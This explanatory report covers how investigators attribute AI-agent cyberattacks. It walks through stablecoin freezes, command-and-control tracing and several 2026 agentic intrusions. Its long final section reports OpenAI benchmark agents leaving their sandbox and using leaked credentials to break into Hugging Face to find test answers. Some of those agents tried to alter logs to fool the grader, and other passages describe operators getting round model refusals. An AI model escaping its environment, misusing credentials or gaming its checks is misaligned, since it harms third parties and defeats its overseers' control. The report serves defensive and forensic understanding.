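Nobody can freeze bitcoin in a self-custodied wallet without the key. Companies that issue the large stablecoins can freeze them, because they control the program that records who holds the coins. Circle (USDC) and Tether (USDT) can add an address to a blocklist, which leaves the balance visible but prevents the holder from transferring it. Tether can also destroy the frozen coins and issue replacements, for example to return money to a victim.

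Investigators have to request a freeze quickly, since an agent can exchange stablecoins for another currency within seconds of receiving them. Wu points out that blockchain payments cannot be reversed, so a freeze is useful only if the money is still in a form somebody can block.

The issuer may not know whose money it has frozen. It has records on customers who buy coins from it or redeem them, but most holders get theirs from an exchange or another person. A freeze can bring the holder forward, because someone who wants the money back has to explain where it came from. The absence of a complaint is weak evidence that no human was involved, since a criminal has reason to keep quiet. An agent with access to email could also write a complaint.

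### Money-laundering rules for wallets and agents

Anti-money-laundering rules mainly apply to companies that hold or move other people's money. A person who installs a wallet and pays for something with their own coins usually doesn't have to register or prove their identity. Identity checks take place when the money passes through an exchange or another regulated company.

Since 30 December 2024, crypto companies in the European Union have had to send information about the payer and the recipient with transfers. If a customer moves more than €1,000 to or from a self-custodied wallet, the company must also assess whether the customer owns or controls it. The customer can show this by signing a message or sending a small test payment. An AI agent with the wallet's key could do either, so the check ties the wallet to a verified customer but doesn't show that a human operates it. From July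 2027, EU rules will also forbid crypto companies from offering anonymous accounts, but they won't ban self-custodied wallets.

US exchanges must pass on customer information when they transfer $3,000 or more to another financial institution. The GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025, extends anti-money-laundering duties to stablecoin issuers and requires them to have the technical ability to freeze coins under a lawful order. It takes effect by 18 January 2027. The act exempts direct transfers between two individuals acting on their own behalf, but it is unclear how this exemption would apply to an agent that nobody controls.

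None of these rules treats an AI agent as a customer in its own right. If an agent uses a company's exchange account, the exchange checks the company and the people behind it. Under US guidance from 2019, if a program accepts and passes on other people's money, the duties of a money transmitter can fall on the program, its owners or operators, or both, though in practice a regulator can fine or prosecute only the people and companies.

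Wu considers responsibility fairly clear when a company deploys an agent, but sees a gap when an anonymous developer runs one on decentralised infrastructure. Such an agent may receive stablecoins in its own wallet and spend them through x402 without dealing with a company that checks identities. If its owner never withdraws profits through an exchange, the best remaining payment lead may be the deposit that first funded the wallet.

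## Command-and-control links

An attacker who has broken into a company's computer needs a connection to send it instructions and get data back. That connection can lead to a person even when the payment trail ends at an anonymous wallet.

In the classic arrangement, the attacker installs a backdoor, a program that gives remote access, on the victim's machine. The backdoor periodically connects to a command-and-control (C2) server to fetch instructions. It starts the connection itself because company firewalls usually allow outgoing connections more readily than incoming ones. The operator signs in to the server, leaves a command and returns later for the result. The victim sees only the server's address, but the server's logs may contain the address the operator signed in from.

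### Following the connection back

Investigators usually start with the victim's traffic records, which show which addresses a machine contacted, when, and how much data was transferred, but normally not the content. If a computer in the accounts department contacts the same unfamiliar address every 54 minutes all night, it probably has a backdoor. The company hosting that address can say who rents the server. It may also have records of other connections to the server, and a connection that arrives shortly before each new command could be the operator's.

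A group that runs one command-and-control server often runs others. Investigators look for them by searching for reused certificates, the digital files a server presents when it sets up an encrypted connection. Attackers often make their own certificate and copy it to several machines, so scanning the internet for that certificate can reveal the other servers. This works badly if the certificate came with a popular hacking tool, because everyone who uses the tool may have it. Two domain names that point to one address may also belong to one person, but a cheap web host can put thousands of unrelated sites on a single address.

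The command-and-control server is better evidence than the traffic around it. Police can seize it, or the hosting company can copy its disk. It may contain the commands, a list of infected machines, stolen files and login records for the control panel the operator uses to issue commands. Each login record gives the address of a machine one step closer to the operator. That machine is often a VPN server or another hijacked computer, and the investigator then has to trace the connection back from there.

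### APT1: operators who logged in

The best-known public example of this kind of tracing is *APT1* (2013), a report by the American security company Mandiant on a Chinese espionage group that had broken into at least 141 organisations. The group reached its victims through "hop points", which were mostly computers hijacked without their owners' knowledge. Mandiant could watch some of these hop points, and between January 2011 and January 2013 it confirmed 1,905 occasions on which members of the group signed in to them with Remote Desktop, a Microsoft tool that shows a distant computer's screen.

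| What Mandiant counted | Total | How many pointed to China |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Desktop sign-ins | 1,905 | 1,849 used a Simplified Chinese keyboard setting |
| Addresses the sign-ins came from | 832 | 817 were Chinese, 788 of them in four Shanghai networks |
| Addresses the group gave to its relay program | 614 | 613 were in the same four networks |
| Addresses of confirmed C2 servers | 849 | 709 were in China |

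The keyboard setting is useful because Remote Desktop sends it automatically, based on the language of the user's own system. The relay addresses are useful because the group had to enter them, even though the hop points were meant to hide them. The group ran a program called HTRAN on the hop points to pass a victim's traffic along to an operator, and HTRAN can't do that without the address of the operator's computer.

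Anyone can fake a single keyboard setting or borrow a Shanghai address, but Mandiant argued that the only alternative to its conclusion was a deception kept up for years without a mistake, in places where the victims were not expected to look. This is persuasive because there is little reason to plant false clues where nobody is likely to find them.

The evidence linking the group to a particular army unit is weaker than the evidence linking it to Shanghai. Two of the four networks serve the Pudong New Area, where Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army had its headquarters, and the unit's known mission resembled the group's. Mandiant also described three online personas, one of whom had registered email accounts with a Shanghai phone number. The company conceded an "unlikely possibility" that a different secret organisation was doing the same work just outside the unit's gates. In 2014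 the US government named five alleged officers of the unit, and Infosecurity Magazine's *FireEye Backs Washington with New APT1 Data Linking Attacks to China* reported that FireEye, Mandiant's new owner, had released further data supporting the link.

The recorded sessions also seemed to be run by people. eWeek described a video in which one attacker struggled with a remote-administration tool for more than an hour, and quoted Mandiant as saying that others logged in and checked their own email.

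### What changes when a model makes the decisions

APT1's operators had to connect to read each result and decide what to do next. In an AI-run attack, the harness sends each result to a model and runs the command the model returns, so nobody has to connect while the attack is under way. The victim's traffic records lead to the machine that hosts the harness, or to a relay in front of it, and an investigator monitoring either one may wait a long time for an operator to sign in.

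Two other links become more useful. One runs from the harness to the model, and the model provider's logs cover it unless the operator runs the model privately. The other runs from a person to the harness's host. Someone normally has to set up the machine, supply an API key and give the agent a task. They may do this through a remote login, the cloud company's website or a chat app that relays messages to the agent. Like HTRAN, a harness can't work until someone has configured it, and the configuration often contains clues to who that person is.

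Logins to the host are harder to interpret than APT1's because agents can also open remote sessions and type commands, so a login record alone no longer shows that a human was there. A graphical desktop session is somewhat better evidence, since most agents work faster through text commands and don't need one. Logins from a home connection, at irregular times and followed by typing mistakes, are stronger evidence still.

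### What a harness host can hold

A C2 server mostly contains commands and results, but a harness host can also contain the reasons for them, because an agent needs written instructions and most harnesses save the agent's conversations.

| What may be on the machine | What it can show about a person | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration files | Which accounts and models the operator chose, and the language of the comments | The file may be a downloaded template, and the keys may be stolen |
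| Notes addressed to a user | That whoever wrote the software expected someone to read them | A model may have written them, and the user may be a later buyer |
| Task and target lists | What someone wanted the agent to do | The agent may have made the list itself |
| Session transcripts | Instructions, corrections and approvals | Another program may have sent them, and operators lie to models |
| Payment settings | The account that pays for the model or the server | The payer may be a victim or a reseller |
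| Administrator logins and command history | When someone used the machine, and from where | Agents leave similar entries, and either can delete them |
| Alert settings | The chat account that receives news of a success | The account may be borrowed, or belong to a bot |

Alerts sent to a messaging app can be especially useful evidence of a human operator, because an AI agent doesn't need phone notifications. The DFIR Report's *Bissa scanner exposed* (2026) describes a server that searched for passwords and API keys on a large scale and reported to its operator through the messaging app Telegram. The settings exposed the operator's public handles. Other files showed that the operator sorted the results and focused on victims that seemed valuable, particularly in finance, cryptocurrency and retail.

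Sometimes the attackers' own software distinguishes human activity from machine activity. VMRay's *Execution level analysis of a Russian speaking multi operator intrusion campaign* describes a control console that tagged each entry as either written by a human operator or posted by an agent. The tags are accurate only if the console sorted the entries correctly, but the group had no obvious reason to mislabel its own records.

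A target list is much less informative. Cisco Talos' *UAT-10147 Chinese-speaking adversary integrates agentic AI into post-compromise operations* describes a list of about 170,000 web addresses found in an open directory on a C2 server. No one chose that many sites individually, so the list reveals little about what anyone wanted beyond access to a great many servers.

#### Counting prompts

Transcripts give a rough measure of how closely a person supervised an agent. VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* summarises a case from the winter of 2025–26 in which the security company Gambit recovered 1,088 prompts and 5,317 commands that AI had carried out. That is about five commands per prompt, so if a person typed most of the prompts, they were following the attack closely.

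The pattern was very different in a card-theft operation of November 2026, which the security company SOCRadar reconstructed from an exposed server. *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Payment Cards From Three Payment Processors* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the operator ran 28 automated assessments of payment companies with Strix, an open-source agent that finds security weaknesses. Strix made more than 40,000 tool calls and, Faisal says, worked from a single prompt asking for an "authorized security assessment". Even if each assessment had its own prompt, Strix made an average of over 1,400 tool calls per prompt. This person launched the agent and largely left it alone, at least during that stage. The false claim of authorisation suggests they knew the model might otherwise refuse.

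The same server had payment information showing that the operator paid for the model through OpenRouter, which charged $75.77 for 24 of the assessments. OpenRouter should therefore have a matching account. The charge looks low for the 7.44 billion tokens Strix used, at about one cent per million. A very cheap model and heavy discounts for repeated text could explain it, but an investigator should also check whether the operator used a different account or a stolen key for part of the work.

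### Four operations from 2026

#### exploit_agent

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes attackers moving from simple prompting to autonomous multi-agent frameworks. Its main example is a system Google named exploit_agent. The system watches widely used software for security updates, compares the code before and after each update, works out which weakness was repaired, and then writes and launches an attack (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). It used both frontier models and models on the operators' own hardware. Google believes this was the first attack that AI carried out from beginning to end without a human in the loop.

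According to *Google a repéré des pirates qui laissent l’IA trouver et exploiter* (Loupia, 2026), Google found the tool on a server that its users had left unprotected. The files included a configuration file with comments in Russian and an instruction to enter the API keys for "auto-exploitation" there and not in a chat.

That instruction shows that "no human in the loop" can still leave setup work to a person, since somebody was supposed to obtain keys and paste them into a file. The warning about the chat also reads like an AI coding assistant addressing its user, which would mean a human was talking to the assistant while it built the system. Lazzaroni (2026), in *Google découvre une véritable usine à pirater pilotée par l'IA*, describes the human role as limited, which fits this evidence better than "none". The attack may well have run unattended once someone had set it up.

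The file gives much less evidence of who that person was. Google's attribution to Russian speakers rests on the language of the comments, and Google named no group or state. In 2013, fluent Russian would have been decent evidence of a Russian-speaking programmer, but a language model can now write Russian comments for anyone, and groups may also sell or share their tools. The comments still make a Russian-speaking user more likely, because few people want instructions in a language they can't read, but a careful impostor could produce them in seconds. Stolen data on the server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets, which does little to narrow down who was responsible.

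#### BOSSAI

*BOSSAI*, a November 2026 report by the security company Acronis, describes a person working from Taiwan who built a network of twelve AI agents and used it to target hundreds of organisations in eleven countries. Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services, including the theft of medical data.

The operator's arguments with the models are some of the best evidence of a human. Commercial models helped to build the infrastructure but repeatedly refused to attack anything. Several asked for proof that the work was legal, which the operator never supplied. Chinese open models also refused and lectured the operator about the law. The operator then switched to "abliterated" models, which are modified to remove their built-in refusals, and ran them locally. These were less capable and made many mistakes. The exchanges bear on intent more directly than server bills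 could, because they show the operator rephrasing refused requests and eventually changing tools.

The operator controlled the agents more loosely during the attacks. The operator had told the agents not to bother them, and the agents complied. They passed over a Honduran military base, which the operator might have found valuable, because they judged it to be out of scope. Nobody seems to have reviewed such decisions as they happened. The records therefore show that someone wanted to break into organisations and built the means to do it, but probably didn't choose each victim. Evidence of that intent and preparation may be enough for a prosecutor.

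#### CyberCartel

Straiker, which sells security for AI agents, says in *CARLIY0S* (October 2026) that members of the criminal group CyberCartel had been attacking Latin American financial institutions for more than a decade before they built an AI system called CARLIY0S. They operated behind a front company, Hexagon Security Labs Mexico. Straiker recovered scripts, model settings and a shared store of knowledge, and on 24 September it accessed a snapshot of the group's database of stolen credentials, which had 4,493 records.

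The model settings make it harder to tell who chose the targets. The group set up four roles based on Anthropic's Claude to weigh attack options and debate targets, one of which was to act as arbiter and return the final decision. In the GTG-1002 campaign, humans had made that decision themselves. But the settings show only how the group meant the system to work, not how often a person overruled the arbiter or whether anyone had already narrowed the choice to banks.

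Here the human principal is easier to establish from evidence outside the AI system. A group that has operated for ten years has earlier victims, habits and perhaps police files. The front company may be only a name and a logo, but if it is a registered business, it may also have directors, a bank account and a tax number.

#### The 27 companies

*AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) describes an operation that Gambit reconstructed from a staging server, a machine where an attacker keeps tools and stolen files. Between 10 and 15 September 2026, the operation began 105 attack projects and compromised at least 27 companies to varying degrees. It took details of at least 600,000 unexpired payment cards from two of them. According to PCWPlus' *600 ezer bankkártya adatait lophatták el AI-ügynökök segítségével*, the operation used three open-source harnesses: Strix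 to look for weaknesses, Cairn to exploit them, and Hermes to direct the operation and join in the attacks.

Sela describes the agents as running "almost entirely unattended". Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-агенты взломали десятки магазинов и украли данные 600 тысяч карт*, says that one operator steered them with short commands. These descriptions are compatible, and a person who starts each project by typing a few words is directing a crime even if the agents then work alone for hours. Constantin (2026), in *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan*, lists Claude, DeepSeek and GLM among the models, so several providers in at least two countries may have records of those commands.

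The case also shows how written instructions can be evidence of intent. In one break-in, the agent's cleanup routine destroyed the victim's data. The destruction looks accidental, because a thief who wants card numbers from a working shop gains nothing from wrecking it. But Gambit found that the attacker's playbook included instructions for deletion and cleanup that could disrupt a company. Whoever wrote the playbook at least accepted that risk, unless a model wrote it and no person read it.

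Sela sorts the evidence for the break-ins into three types: stolen data and tools on the server, card-stealing code that Gambit confirmed on live websites, and logs and claims by the agents. The agents' claims are the least reliable. Acronis found that BOSSAI's agents hallucinated, especially when handling a lot of data, so an agent that reports a successful break-in may be wrong.

### How much outsiders can check

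All four accounts come from companies that sell security products or services and can use a dramatic discovery as advertising. That isn't a reason to dismiss them. Acronis, for example, spends much of its account on how badly the agents performed, which makes its discovery less dramatic. But readers mostly have to accept the companies' descriptions of what was on the servers.

Mandiant set a fairly high standard in 2013 by releasing more than 3,000 technical indicators, 13 encryption certificates and videos of the attackers' sessions, though it didn't release everything. Acronis published indicators, and Straiker published a picture of the group's dashboard. Some of Gambit's evidence was visible on the victims' websites, and public scanning services had recorded some of the code that the attackers later removed. Gambit also called its report interim. None of the companies appears to have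 released a full copy of what it recovered. They have good reasons not to, since the files contain victims' passwords and personal data, but a court could examine the files privately.

How a company got the files also matters. Anyone can download an open directory, but researchers who break into a criminal's server may be breaking the law. VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* states in its title that its researchers broke in. A defendant could also argue that whoever broke in might have changed the files, so investigators would want a copy made before anyone touched them, or matching records from the hosting company.

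Shared tools can also create false links. Strix and Cairn appear in both the Gambit and SOCRadar cases, and both operations stole payment cards, but this doesn't show that the same person was responsible, because anyone can download the tools. Google has also seen Cairn used against other targets, along with PentAGI, the framework on which CyberCartel built its system. SOCRadar has not linked its case to any known group, according to ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026). CISA's *Russian Military Cyber Actors Target US and Global Critical Infrastructure* similarly warns that the use of publicly available hacking tools shouldn't count as malicious without evidence that the attacker used or controlled them. A shared API key or alert account would be much stronger evidence of a link.

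The number of people is also hard to infer. Mandiant reasoned that an operation with over 1,000 servers needed at least dozens of operators. One person with twelve AI agents can now target hundreds of organisations, so the size of an operation is weak evidence of how many people run it. Investigators can also undercount, because "one operator" may mean one login, which several people can share.

### When nobody saw an operator sign in

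Suppose investigators examine a harness host and find an agent attacking a ministry, with no sign of anyone logging in. Whether they can reasonably conclude that no person was directing the agent depends on how much of the operation they could see, and for how long.

APT1 shows how easily brief monitoring can miss human operators. About 140 of the group's confirmed server addresses were outside China. If the 1,905 sign-ins had been spread evenly across 140 hop points, each would have had one roughly every 54 days. Someone watching a single hop point for four days would have had more than a 90% chance of seeing no sign-ins, although dozens of people were probably at work. They would have had to watch for about 160 days to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. This calculation is rough because Mandiant missed many sign-ins, so the true rate was higher, but people also tend to sign in several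 times in one day and then stay away, which makes a period with no sign-ins more likely.

The evidence in the 2026 cases mostly covers short periods. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026) relies on open directories that the security company Hunt.io found between 9 and 13 July. The directories show an agent mapping a government network by itself, which is good evidence that nobody was guiding it step by step that week, but someone may have returned to read the results after 13 July. VULONE's operator ran 66 operations in sixteen days from a single exposed server, but a second, better-protected server would not have appeared in the same leak.

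Operators can also replace machines. InternetUA's *Хакер за допомогою ШІ-агентів викрав дані понад 600 тисяч банківських карток* (2026) reported that Gambit worked with Cloudflare and the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation to block the infrastructure behind the attacks on retailers. Cloudflare said the attacker kept creating new servers, which makes the recovered server one part of a changing set. The new servers are also evidence that someone, or some software, noticed the loss and responded.

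Exposed servers are probably an unrepresentative sample, too, because researchers see the operators who made a mistake or whose agents did. CybersecAsia describes a Hermes agent that started a web server in its operator's working directory, which published the API keys, target lists and session logs. The same operator had used proxies and switched off logging to make attribution harder. On a machine like that, missing login records are almost no evidence of whether anyone logged in, but the session logs that the agent exposed may provide a lot.

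Even complete login records would not show a person who never signs in to the host. That person might send instructions through Telegram, change the agent's task in the cloud company's web console, or edit a file on another site that the agent reads every morning. An investigator has to check the records for these routes too. The evidence may strongly support a finding that, for example, nobody intervened on the server between 9 and 13 July, without establishing that nobody was in charge.

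### Hijacked machines and public relays

Traffic records often lead to a victim's machine. Of the 832 addresses from which APT1's operators signed in, 15 were outside China, mostly in the United States. Mandiant confirmed that some of these were additional hop points, machines used to relay the operators' traffic. An investigator with only those records could have wrongly accused an American company of the spying.

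AI gives attackers another reason to hijack computers, because models need expensive processors. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that Google suspects a China-linked group, UNC6508, of breaking into cloud accounts and running an open-weight model there. This would have kept the group's prompts out of any AI company's logs. The account owners would have been billed, as with a stolen API key, and might have seemed to be running the agent.

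Several signs can distinguish a hijacked machine from one its owner uses for an attack. A hijacked machine usually has an ordinary job, such as running a shop's website, and the harness appears on it suddenly. It may also have traces of the break-in, such as a backdoor or a new administrator account. The attacker's connections come from elsewhere and may continue while the owner's staff are asleep. An owner who reports the problem and hands over the disk is less likely to be responsible, and the disk may contain the address of the next machine. An owner could still have infected their own server to have an excuse, but renting one is cheap and takes much less effort.

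Attackers also send instructions through services that millions of people use. According to OffSeq's *New Tomiris tools and techniques*, the espionage group Tomiris uses Telegram and Discord as C2 channels. The victim's traffic then leads to the chat company rather than the principal, but the company has an account to look up, often with a phone number or email address and a record of sign-ins. An investigator may learn more from that account than from a rented server in a country that ignores requests. The agent that broke into Hugging Face also used a relay.

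CloudSEK's *AI agent driven offensive operation crypto wallet credential compromise* describes an exposed server whose operator was developing a command-and-control (C2) system based on a public blockchain in late July 2026. An infected machine can read instructions from the ledger like anyone else, and no company can take them down or identify the operator from a customer account. But adding an instruction normally costs a fee, and the payment stays on the ledger, where investigators can trace the wallet that funded it.

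## How the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion was traced to OpenAI

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is a good test of these trails because Hugging Face and OpenAI have both since explained what happened. OpenAI was running the AI agents that broke in, but nobody there seems to have ordered or wanted this. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. They got out of an isolated test environment, then used leaked credentials and software flaws to enter Hugging Face's production systems and look for the benchmark's answers.

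Redwood Research investigated the incident with the research group METR and found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used an improvised message board, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the intrusion to an unreleased research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which it sells.

### What each company had

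Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes more than 17,000 recorded events and concludes that an autonomous agent system drove the attack from beginning to end. The company had already reported the attack to law enforcement.

The agents ran on OpenAI's own models, which it was testing with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face did not know which model they used, and wrongly suggested either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without any. An investigator who considered only those two possibilities would have looked for a private machine or a customer account at a model provider, and found neither.

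| | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The acts | Logs of what the agents did on its systems | Transcripts of the agents' runs, including their reasoning |
| Credentials | Knowledge of which ones the intruder had taken | Copies that the agents had collected |
| Infrastructure | The abused user accounts, the relay and a storage account | The server through which the agents reached the internet, and the same storage account |
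| What it lacked | Who had started the agents, and why | The knowledge that they had broken into another company |

OpenAI could have answered Hugging Face's main question from its own records, but had no reason to search them until it suspected its own agents.

### From 16 to 20 July

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI's technical report dates this contact to 17 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates it to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August. OpenAI's agents had started trying to fetch material from Hugging Face on 8 July, more than a week before either date. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face disclosed the incident.

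At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's research systems. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. The alert concerned the agents' attacks on OpenAI itself, and nothing in it pointed to Hugging Face.

The investigation led staff to an account at a storage company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. The account belonged to a user whose login details had leaked online, and the agents had been keeping files there since 9 July. The files included Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again to have the credentials revoked, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with the intrusion into its own systems.

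Hugging Face's investigators had found the same storage account, along with the hostname of an OpenAI server running Artifactory, which supplies software packages to machines without direct internet access. The two companies realised they were investigating the same incident, and OpenAI said so publicly the next day.

The later report shows that OpenAI's security team had caught a part of the agents' activity other than the attack on Hugging Face's servers, and that the link to Hugging Face came from the conversation about credentials. OpenAI's first statement is easy to misread on this point because it said the team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally" directly after describing the attack (OpenAI, 2026).

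### How strong the credential match was

A shared credential is a strong link only if few other people could have had it, and that was uncertain here. *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), a study by the AI security company HiddenLayer, found that the agents had left working credentials in public Hugging Face repositories, where anyone watching could have copied them. The storage account's login had also leaked before the agents found it, so an unrelated intruder could have had either those credentials or the login.

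OpenAI's report presents the credential match only as making a connection possible, and the storage account and hostname as further support. Together, the three are much harder to explain as a coincidence, because an unrelated intruder would have needed to hold the same credentials, use the same storage account and leave traces of OpenAI's server in Hugging Face's evidence, all within about a week.

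OpenAI's transcripts are the best evidence because they show the agents carrying out the acts. The agents sometimes tried to erase or alter their own message logs to fool the automated grader, but OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately read.

METR and Redwood have checked part of this account, using data from OpenAI. But Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period covers the intrusion, but not the earlier activity in May or the days when the companies linked the intrusion to OpenAI.

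Ticong (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute*, reported on 27 July that Hugging Face's CEO, Clément Delangue, had asked OpenAI to release the transcripts. A week after the match, Hugging Face knew whose agents had broken in but apparently still lacked the records that would best explain why they did it.

### What an outsider would have found

Suppose OpenAI had stayed silent and an outside investigator had followed each trail from Hugging Face's systems:

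| Trail | What the investigator would have found | Whom it pointed to |
|---|---|---|
| Registrations | Hugging Face accounts whose access credentials had leaked | The account owners, who were victims |
| API keys and provider logs | No customer's account, because OpenAI was running the models itself | Nobody |
| Cloud services | A program belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, which the agents used as a relay | The customer, another victim |
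| Payments | No known purchase by the agents | Nobody |
| Control links | Instructions in a public Hugging Face dataset and files in the storage account | Hugging Face itself, and another victim |

Every name in the table belongs to someone the agents had used. OpenAI counted four hijacked accounts on four services other than Hugging Face. The agents used one as a relay and one for storage, and only read data in the other two. They also used free public websites to store text and take screenshots, which required no break-in.

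The lack of purchases could have been a clue. Hundreds of agents need a lot of computing power, so an investigator who found no purchase or theft on that scale could have suspected an organisation with its own computers. That would have been correct, but many companies, universities and governments fit that description.

An investigator would not have found a human operator either. According to HiddenLayer, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from a campaign that lasted roughly 108 hours, an average of one every 22 seconds. A person following the work would probably have stopped some of it as wasteful. The agents wrote the same tool at least three times, and guessed filenames in sequence when a single directory listing would have shown them.

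#### Clues in what the agents wanted

The agents' own files were better evidence of who might be behind the operation. HiddenLayer recovered files from two public repositories, covering about eight and a half hours of the campaign. One tool searched Hugging Face's systems for terms that named the benchmark and the group that publishes its grading service. Few people need the answers to an AI benchmark unless they are testing a model on it, so these search terms should have made AI developers much stronger suspects.

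This clue is easier to interpret in hindsight, though, and HiddenLayer published its analysis ten days after OpenAI's admission. The files also included tools for cataloguing a cloud account, examining stored copies of disks and trying to reach a database. HiddenLayer says nothing in the files would distinguish this toolkit from that of an attacker with much broader aims. Before the admission, an investigator might have thought the benchmark was one of many things a data thief wanted.

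The quality of the code didn't help trace the intrusion, because on the same day the agents produced both properly constructed encryption and a crude eight-line program for stealing credentials. HiddenLayer thinks that judging an attacker by their best tool, as investigators often do, is unreliable when the attacker is an agent.

### How long it might have taken without OpenAI

Nobody can know how long attribution would have taken if OpenAI had not contacted Hugging Face on 20 July. The estimates here are inferences from the evidence the companies have described.

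The hostname was probably the fastest way to trace the intrusion to OpenAI. If it contained OpenAI's name, an investigator could have asked the company about it within days. But the server could have been another victim's machine, like APT1's American relays, so the investigator might have contacted OpenAI to warn it rather than accuse it. Even a warning could have prompted OpenAI to check its own systems. Hugging Face had the hostname by 20 July, but neither company has said that the hostname led Hugging Face to suspect OpenAI.

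Another way to trace the intrusion was to ask Modal and the storage company for their connection logs. The agents sent many of their requests through public web services, so the first address might only have led to another intermediary and another legal request. I expect each step would have taken weeks, or longer if a company had already deleted its logs.

Asking model providers to search their logs for the name of a stolen file could have produced a misleading answer. The agents ran in OpenAI's research environment, so a search limited to customer accounts could have found nothing, and OpenAI might have truthfully told investigators that none of its customers was responsible.

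On this evidence, an investigator could plausibly have suspected OpenAI within a few weeks, mainly because of the hostname and the search for benchmark answers. Proof would probably have taken months, since it required someone to search OpenAI's research logs. Without the hostname, the agent behind the attack might have remained unidentified.

### The accounts hijacked in May

A later discovery suggests that this kind of activity can go unnoticed for months. In September 2026, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face user accounts as early as 13 May. The agents used the accounts to send unusually formatted files to Hugging Face's servers, according to *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal. Wiedermann-Moeller and others who reviewed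 the evidence thought this looked like an attempt to map or test the network. They found no evidence that it had succeeded, and neither they nor OpenAI found a link to the July intrusion.

OpenAI had already disclosed part of this in its August report, which describes how on 13 May an agent used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential to look for a missing protein-database file it needed. The researchers said the probing appeared to go further. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the event and had privately told Hugging Face about the activity Wiedermann-Moeller flagged.

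The report also describes an episode on 26 May, in which agents found six exposed Hugging Face credentials and set up relays on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion either. By then, its agents had therefore been using other people's Hugging Face accounts for about two months.

Outsiders attributed the May probing to OpenAI's agents largely because of how it was carried out. Tom Hegel, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, said it matched what the agents were known to do "to a tee". Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, agreed. This is weaker evidence than a shared secret, because another lab's agents might behave similarly if stuck on a similar task. But OpenAI admitted that one of its agents had used a Hugging Face user's credential on the same day as the probing, which makes that alternative much less likely.

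This comparison was possible only because OpenAI and Hugging Face had by then described the agents' behaviour in detail. Someone who noticed the odd files in May would have had nothing to match them to. Even with those descriptions, the probing went undiscovered for about four months. That delay is a poor guide to how long the July case would have taken, because Hugging Face was actively investigating that intrusion and had much more evidence.

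### Who made the link in other cases

Outside researchers have since linked OpenAI's agents to more incidents, including one that affected RubyGems, a public repository of Ruby software, and another that affected a dormant German wiki. Two people familiar with the RubyGems case told Reuters that OpenAI's employees did not realise its AI was responsible until after the Nightingale Collective had found the activity.

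| Incident | Who made the link to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July intrusion | OpenAI and Hugging Face, by comparing evidence |
| Hugging Face, use of a credential on 13 May | OpenAI, from its own records |
| Hugging Face, wider probing from 13 May | An independent researcher, with support from outside experts |
| Hugging Face, relays on 26 May | OpenAI, from its own records |
| RubyGems | The Nightingale Collective |
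| German wiki | Outside researchers |

No victim in these cases is known to have made the link without help. OpenAI had the best records but sometimes did not find the activity until an outsider pointed it out. Reuters reported that OpenAI acknowledged some of the incidents only after third parties made them public. The table includes only incidents that somebody noticed, so it probably overstates how often attribution succeeds.

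A lab can make tracing easier by recording which run made each outgoing request. OpenAI had given many of its research workloads the same Artifactory credential, which didn't identify the individual agent, just as a shared API key doesn't identify the individual programmer. It removed the shared credential from new workloads in early July, but the agents found other ways to use the Artifactory server.

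### No operator, but an owner

Hugging Face was right that the attack ran autonomously. The agents' message board also supports OpenAI's claim that they were looking for test answers and that no person had sent them to steal data. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed, so by my calculation an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. This pattern fits agents looking for help when they were stuck better than it fits agents ordered to take whatever they could from Hugging Face.

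Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, reached a similar view, telling Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". HiddenLayer is more cautious and says motive can't be determined from the files it recovered. The argument that no malicious human directed the agent therefore depends heavily on records that OpenAI controls, although METR and Redwood examined those from the main days of the attack.

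OpenAI staff made decisions that affected what happened. They ran the tests with reduced safeguards and instructed the models to pursue advanced exploitation. On 27 June, staff investigated suspicious scanning inside the research network, linked it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, they found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the Artifactory server. They took the server offline and had a replacement running by the next day. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again within about a day.

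A court or regulator considering negligence would want to examine these decisions, but they are not evidence that anyone wanted the intrusion. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Hugging Face could not see any of this.

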